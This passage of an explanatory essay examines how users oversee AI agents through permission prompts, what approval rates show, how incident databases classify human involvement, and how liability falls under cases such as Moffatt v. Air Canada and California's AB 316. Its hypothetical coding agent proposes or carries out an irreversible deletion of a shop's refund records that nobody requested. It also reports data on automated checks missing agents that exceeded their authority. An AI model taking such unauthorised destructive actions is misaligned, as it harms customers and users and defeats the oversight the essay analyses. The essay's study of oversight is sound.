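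The criminal penalty was for the false report, not for how the car drove. Nobody was in the driver's seat to face a charge like the one against Vasquez. The operator of a driverless car also has no driver to share the compensation for a crash, as Tesla had in Florida. If a driverless taxi alone had caused the Key Largo crash, its operator and manufacturer could have owed the full $129 million in compensation instead of Tesla's one-third share. They could still try to reduce their share by blaming other road users, such as the driver who first hit the pedestrian in San Francisco.

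## AI agents that ask the user to approve their actions

Many AI agents ask the user before they act, whereas a driver who supervises a car gets no warning before its software makes a mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic is an American AI company that makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software.

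The user gives an agent a goal, and the agent's language model chooses a first step and writes it as a command. The software around the model checks whether that kind of command needs permission. If it does, the software shows the user the command in a permission prompt and waits. Once the user approves, the software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

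At each prompt, the user decides whether to approve a proposed action, and a single request can lead to dozens of prompts. The user can't review them all at the start because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper, points out that the user now has two jobs that come from different fields. The job of preventing accidental harm comes from aviation, and the job of authorising serious actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The user does both with one click when answering a permission prompt.

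### One coding task under three settings

Suppose that a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that has charged 300 customers twice for delivery. The agent corrects the calculation, runs the shop's tests and finds the duplicate charges in the live database. It then proposes to delete them so that the accounts add up. But those entries are the shop's only record of who is owed a refund. (The case is hypothetical.)

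If the programmer must approve each action, the deletion might be the twelfth prompt she sees. She can refuse it and tell the agent to mark the entries for refund instead. If she has gone to lunch, the agent can't delete the entries while she is away. Claude Code works much like this by default, asking before it runs commands or changes files.

In the second setting, only risky actions need approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which another AI model does most of the approving. The agent can read files and edit the project's code freely, while the second model checks riskier actions and blocks any that the user doesn't seem to have authorised. It would probably block the deletion, which is irreversible and not something the programmer requested. The agent then looks for a safer approach, and she hears about the blocked actions only after three in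 a row or 20 in one session. A stricter version would send every risky action to her. In both versions, whoever defines "risky" decides which actions a person gets to judge.

Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic considers the check a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn approval prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads each prompt carefully.

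In the third setting, the agent needs no approval and deletes the entries as soon as it reaches that step. The programmer may be watching and able to interrupt, but the command could finish before she has read it. She can restore the old code from the project's saved versions, but the entries only if the shop has a backup. Anthropic calls this setting unsafe in most situations.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a distinction by Baum and Laux to argue that approving each of an agent's actions differs in kind from only monitoring the agent. A programmer who must approve each action is a necessary part of the process, while one who only monitors stands outside it and can correct it. On this view, someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. That seems right for a user who would approve anything, but a user who usually approves quickly might still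 stop at the word "delete".

### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company links this to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

As with the loan officers, a high approval rate doesn't show that users are inattentive, since many prompts concern harmless steps, such as running a test. Suppose two programmers each see 200 prompts in a day, four of them for harmful actions, and each refuses 14. One refuses the four harmful actions and ten others that she would rather do differently. The other approves all four harmful actions and refuses 14 harmless ones because he dislikes the agent's coding style. Both approve 93% of the prompts, and Douer and Meyer's formula for the user's share doesn't distinguish between them either.

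Reading 200 prompts at 10 seconds each also takes about 33 minutes. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later study by Anthropic, or four hours a day over a five-day week. The review would therefore take up about 14% of the programmer's time with the agent.

Ten seconds is enough to read a short command, but not to find out whether the duplicate entries are the only record of the refunds. If she spent a minute on each prompt, the review would take three hours and 20 minutes. At one second each, it would take just over three minutes, but she would probably miss the problem.

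*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues from this trade-off that general-purpose AI is harder to check than a narrow tool. A person using a narrow tool only has to judge whether its output makes sense in a wider context that she knows well. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis, so checking it properly requires the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save. The argument is strongest where checking an answer takes as long as producing it. Software is often easier to check because a programmer can run a test in seconds, but the shop's tests would not have shown that the refund records mattered.

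*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it impossible by construction to approve each action of an agent on a long task. This overstates the software's limits, because Claude Code can ask about each command. The claim is more convincing when applied to people, who can't give the two-hundredth prompt the attention they gave the first. The book suggests matching the kind of oversight to the stakes and requiring approval of individual actions only above a certain value or when they affect a vulnerable person.

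### How experienced users supervise an agent

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same data less favourably, reporting that these users grant the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate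 nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

Nor is an interruption always a correction. Anthropic sorted 500,000 of them by reason:

| Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
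| To change what they had asked for | 5% |

The table covers only the common reasons. An increase in interruptions could mean that users were catching more mistakes, or that they were giving the agent harder tasks and had more to explain. Anthropic acknowledges the second possibility. A simpler explanation for the change in approvals is that new users start with prompts switched on and may take a while to change the settings.

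The most experienced users may be unusual too. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent's work had probably stopped using it by then.

The study also covers agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 73% of all actions, but the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample of nearly a million, and some of these may have been tests. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits.

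Agents can also stop on their own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions direct the user's attention to the steps where the model is unsure. They would not have helped the shop if the model had been confident that the duplicates were safe to delete.

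Anthropic argues that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from such a policy, but its argument is consistent with what happened when radiologists and judges had the final say over advice. Anthropic's data show how often users approved actions and interrupted agents, but not how many harmful actions each method stopped, so they do not settle the matter.

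### Counting incidents by human involvement

Incident databases record cases in which AI systems caused harm, including some in which a person had approved the system's action. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three such databases. In half of the 1,901 incidents they studied in detail, the companies involved had not warned investors about that type of risk.

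The researchers also used AI models to label who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. Their categories, applied to the shop's lost refunds, would be:

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Nobody reviewed the act or could stop it | The agent deletes the entries overnight |
| On the loop | A person monitored the system and could intervene | The programmer watches the agent work without prompts |
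| In the loop | A person approved or carried out each decision | She approves the deletion |
| Human support | The act was a person's, with AI as a tool | She decides to delete the entries and has AI write the command |
| Unknown | The reports don't show who was involved | A news story says only that "an AI error" lost the records |

Under the study's rules, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, so if the programmer had approved a command that wiped her own project, her approval would not have made it a human-in-the-loop incident. An organisation counts as in the loop only if a person reviews each case; an automatic cut-off applied to every case does not qualify.

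The paper does not report what share of incidents fell into each category, although its public dataset includes the labels. Even with those shares, nobody could tell which arrangement is safest without knowing how often people use each one. Suppose that 60 incidents came from 60 million actions people had approved, and 40 came from 4 million actions systems had taken without approval. Approved actions would account for more of the incidents, but their rate would be one per million, compared with ten per million for unapproved actions.

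The incidents are also not a random sample, because when a user refuses a harmful command, nothing happens and no database records it. Organisations may also require approval mainly for dangerous actions, which would make approval look worse than it is. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. In their filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. MIT gives a similar warning about its own analysis of one of the databases, because people report incidents voluntarily.

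The 1,901 incidents are a particularly poor guide to agents. They involve companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and five companies account for 76% of them. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which make widely used coding agents, because they were private.

### The company that deploys the agent

If the shop's customers never get their refunds, they will normally claim against the shop. It charged them twice, and it owes them the refund whether a programmer or an agent deleted the records.

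Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

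Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal described this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

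The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong statement, not an agent that bought or deleted something. Its reasoning still applies naturally to an agent that a company allows to act on its customers' accounts. The airline was held responsible even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer.

### California's AB 316

A California statute applies a similar principle. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

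The law removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. An injured person must still prove, for example, that the defendant was careless or that the product was defective. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

That last argument makes the permission prompt important. Although the agent's supplier can't defend itself by blaming the AI, it can argue that the programmer approved the deletion, and it may have a log to prove it. The log would be strong evidence if the prompt had clearly warned her that the deletion was permanent and affected live customer records. It would be much weaker if the prompt had shown only a line of code and had followed 150 other prompts that day. If courts ignored that difference, suppliers could protect themselves by adding more prompts, which would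 make each one less useful and bring the programmer close to being a moral crumple zone.

A company cannot fully excuse an AI system's mistake by saying it was unpredictable. Erica Stanford, a lawyer at CMS, writes in GLI's *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2025) that unexpected behaviour is a predictable category of risk in machine learning, even if nobody can predict the particular mistake. Companies will therefore probably have to show that they took reasonable steps against it, such as monitoring the system and giving it a safe state to return to.

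### What a user's approval can authorise

A user can authorize an agent to do only what the user has the right to do. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding strong evidence that the agent entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. The case concerns access to a website, not compensation for a harmful act, but it shows why a user's approval may not be enough to protect the company that supplies the agent.

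A user's approval may matter less than she expects in a dispute with a seller. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. If a user's agent orders 100 printers instead of ten, she may have to pay for all 100 even though she never saw the order. The act lets an individual cancel some mistakes she makes when dealing with a seller's automated system, if that system gave her no chance to prevent or correct them. It is unclear whether her own agent's mistakes would count as hers.

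### Contract terms and the supplier's share

The shop could try to recover its losses from the agent's supplier, but the contract may limit it to a small amount. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, users had to check the output, with human review where appropriate, before relying on it. The terms limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, even if an agent destroyed work worth thousands. Large businesses can sometimes negotiate better terms.

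Such limits have a reasonable purpose. A supplier doesn't know whether a customer will use its agent on a hobby project or a hospital's records, and it could hardly offer a cheap subscription if it covered every loss. But the customer often knows less than the supplier about how the agent fails. Consumer law may override some of these limits, and the limits don't normally bind people who never agreed to them. The shop's customers, for example, could still sue the supplier if they had a valid claim in negligence or, in the EU, under the new product liability rules.

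Dividing the loss according to who controlled what would be difficult because an agent's behaviour depends on several layers, which Anthropic lists as the model, the software around it, its tools and its environment. In the shop's case, the supplier built the model and the permission system, the shop gave the agent access to the live database and kept no backup, and the programmer controlled only her answers to the prompts.

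GLI's chapter describes the same two options as for hospitals: sharing liability or making a single party pay. Its model for the second is nuclear law, which makes the operator of a power station liable and requires it to have insurance. If the shop were the single party, it would bear nearly the whole loss unless the law also let it recover more from the supplier than the contract allows.
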